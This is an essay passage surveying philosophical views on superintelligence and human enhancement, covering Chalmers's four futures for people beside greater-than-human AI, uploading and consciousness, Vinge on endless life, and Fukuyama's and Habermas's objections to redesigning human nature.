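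This is a good answer for someone who volunteers, but a compulsory programme has a more serious problem. The people deciding which motives count as better would have the same flawed motives as everyone else, and a government might easily prefer obedience to justice.

There is also no treatment to impose. The hormone oxytocin was an early candidate, and it seemed to make people more trusting with money in a 2005 experiment. Later studies often failed to repeat that result. Other studies suggested that oxytocin can make people favour their own group, a bias that is among those Persson and Savulescu most want to weaken.

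Chalmers considers whether moral improvement might come afterwards, from the machines. Kant thought a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" too, and people wouldn't need to become better first. Hume thought a perfectly rational mind could want anything. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain, so relying on Kant's view would be risky.

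Chalmers also proposes that engineers could give the first human-level systems a strong aversion to creating more intelligent ones, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He calls this far from foolproof, and a competitor could leave out the aversion. If it worked, though, people and institutions would have time to adapt between generations.

### Four places for people afterwards

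Chalmers sees four possibilities for people in a world with greater-than-human AI.

| Option | How people would live | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | They would not | Obviously undesirable |
| Isolation | With little or no contact with the AI, perhaps in a separate virtual world | It would cut people off from progress elsewhere |
| Inferiority | In the same world as the AI, but as its inferiors | It may be unworkable, and it threatens to make human lives much less significant |
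| Integration | As superintelligent systems themselves | It would make people the AI's peers, which he prefers |

Only integration requires people to alter their own minds, and Chalmers doesn't insist on when they do it. Enhancement might produce the first greater-than-human intelligence, or it might come later, with help from AI designed to value human enhancement. Either way, people would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually to keep up.

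Integration through uploading is risky because an upload might not be conscious. Some philosophers hold that consciousness depends on biology. If they are right, an upload would behave like the person without experiencing anything, and a humanity that had uploaded itself would in effect have chosen extinction. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on its material. Chalmers agrees with them. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

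Chalmers supports this view by imagining tiny devices that replace a brain's neurons one at a time, each copying what its neuron did, so the person's behaviour stays the same. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded slowly, the person would go on sincerely reporting vivid experiences that had almost gone. Chalmers finds it more plausible that consciousness would stay. The argument is persuasive but can't replace a test, and no instrument can detect consciousness, so people would have to choose whether to upload before they could be sure they would stay conscious.

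Chalmers argues against being inferior to machines, but inferior ability need not make a life insignificant. People still play and watch chess although a phone can beat the world champion. Altman suggests this is because people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. Chess players, however, still decide when to play and what the rules are. People who depended on far more capable machines might lose that kind of control, which seems a much better reason to fear inferiority.

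### Living without end

Even if an upload is conscious, integration might not preserve the person who chose it. Vinge worried that an endless life would force a mind either to repeat itself or to outgrow its original self. Someone who could remember only about a hundred years would have forgotten 98% of their life by the age of 5,000, and might keep making the same discoveries without knowing it. A larger memory only postpones the problem, so a mind that lived forever would have to keep growing.

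Vinge wrote that the later being "would be everything the original was, but vastly more". Becoming such a being need not end the original person, because ordinary people already survive large changes. A woman of sixty shares few beliefs or wishes with the five-year-old she was, but she still thinks of the child as herself. If an enhanced mind grew slowly enough, no single year would end the person, but small losses would add up. If the enhanced person's closeness to their original self fell by 1% a year, less than 1% of it would remain after 500 years.

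Vinge expected the boundaries between minds to weaken too. Superhuman minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and some would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows. He wondered whether connection speed might then determine where one self stops and another starts. He thought present ideas of good and evil don't fit such a world because they assume separate, unchanging minds. He could see this world as matching many of humanity's happiest dreams or as being much like his worst case.

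He hoped that people who refused to change would be treated kindly, which might even mean letting these "stay-behinds" appear to be masters of "godlike slaves". This is what Chalmers calls inferiority, though the stay-behinds wouldn't know they were inferior.

### Reasons to leave human nature alone

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. People differ in strength, intelligence and looks, but liberal democracies assume that everyone shares some quality that deserves respect, which Fukuyama calls "Factor X". He thinks human dignity comes from reason, language, emotion and other such traits together, so he doesn't identify Factor X with any one of them. If some people redesigned themselves, they might claim more rights than the rest, and he fears that the others would have no good answer.

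He also warns that good and bad traits are hard to separate. In a 2004 article he wrote that people without aggression couldn't defend themselves, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. This argument challenges Pearce, who wants to fundamentally redesign moods and motives. Fukuyama would let doctors use biotechnology to treat disease but have governments restrict its use for enhancement.

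Critics reply that equal rights have never required equal abilities. Einstein had one vote, like everyone else. This argument is convincing for modest enhancement, such as a gain of 5 or even 30 IQ points. It is less convincing for a mind as different from a human's as a human's is from a dog's, since dogs do not have the right to vote. Fukuyama's fear is therefore most reasonable for the kind of superhuman mind Vinge imagined.

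The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raises a narrower objection in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), where he considers parents who choose their children's genes. Teenagers can argue with their upbringing and reject their parents' hopes, but they can't reject their genes. Habermas thinks people whose genes were chosen might not see their lives as their own, or see themselves as the equals of those who designed them. He makes an exception for preventing serious diseases, because parents can assume that the future child would agree.

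Nobody chooses their own genes, so a child with a random genome is no more its author than a child with a chosen one. Habermas would answer that only the chosen genome reflects someone's plans for the child. That is a real difference, but it is smaller when parents choose among existing embryos than when they write new genes, because any of the embryos could have come about without a plan. The objection also doesn't apply to adults who change themselves, so it has little bearing on Pearce's biohackers or Kurzweil's merger.

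Fukuyama and Habermas were writing about biotechnology, which governments could restrict without making anyone worse off than before. But if people kept their nature while superintelligent machines went on improving, they could survive only in isolation or as the machines' inferiors. So anyone who accepts Fukuyama's reasons for restricting enhancement has at least as strong a reason to oppose building such machines. A law that restricted only enhancement would protect equality among people while the gap between people and machines kept growing.
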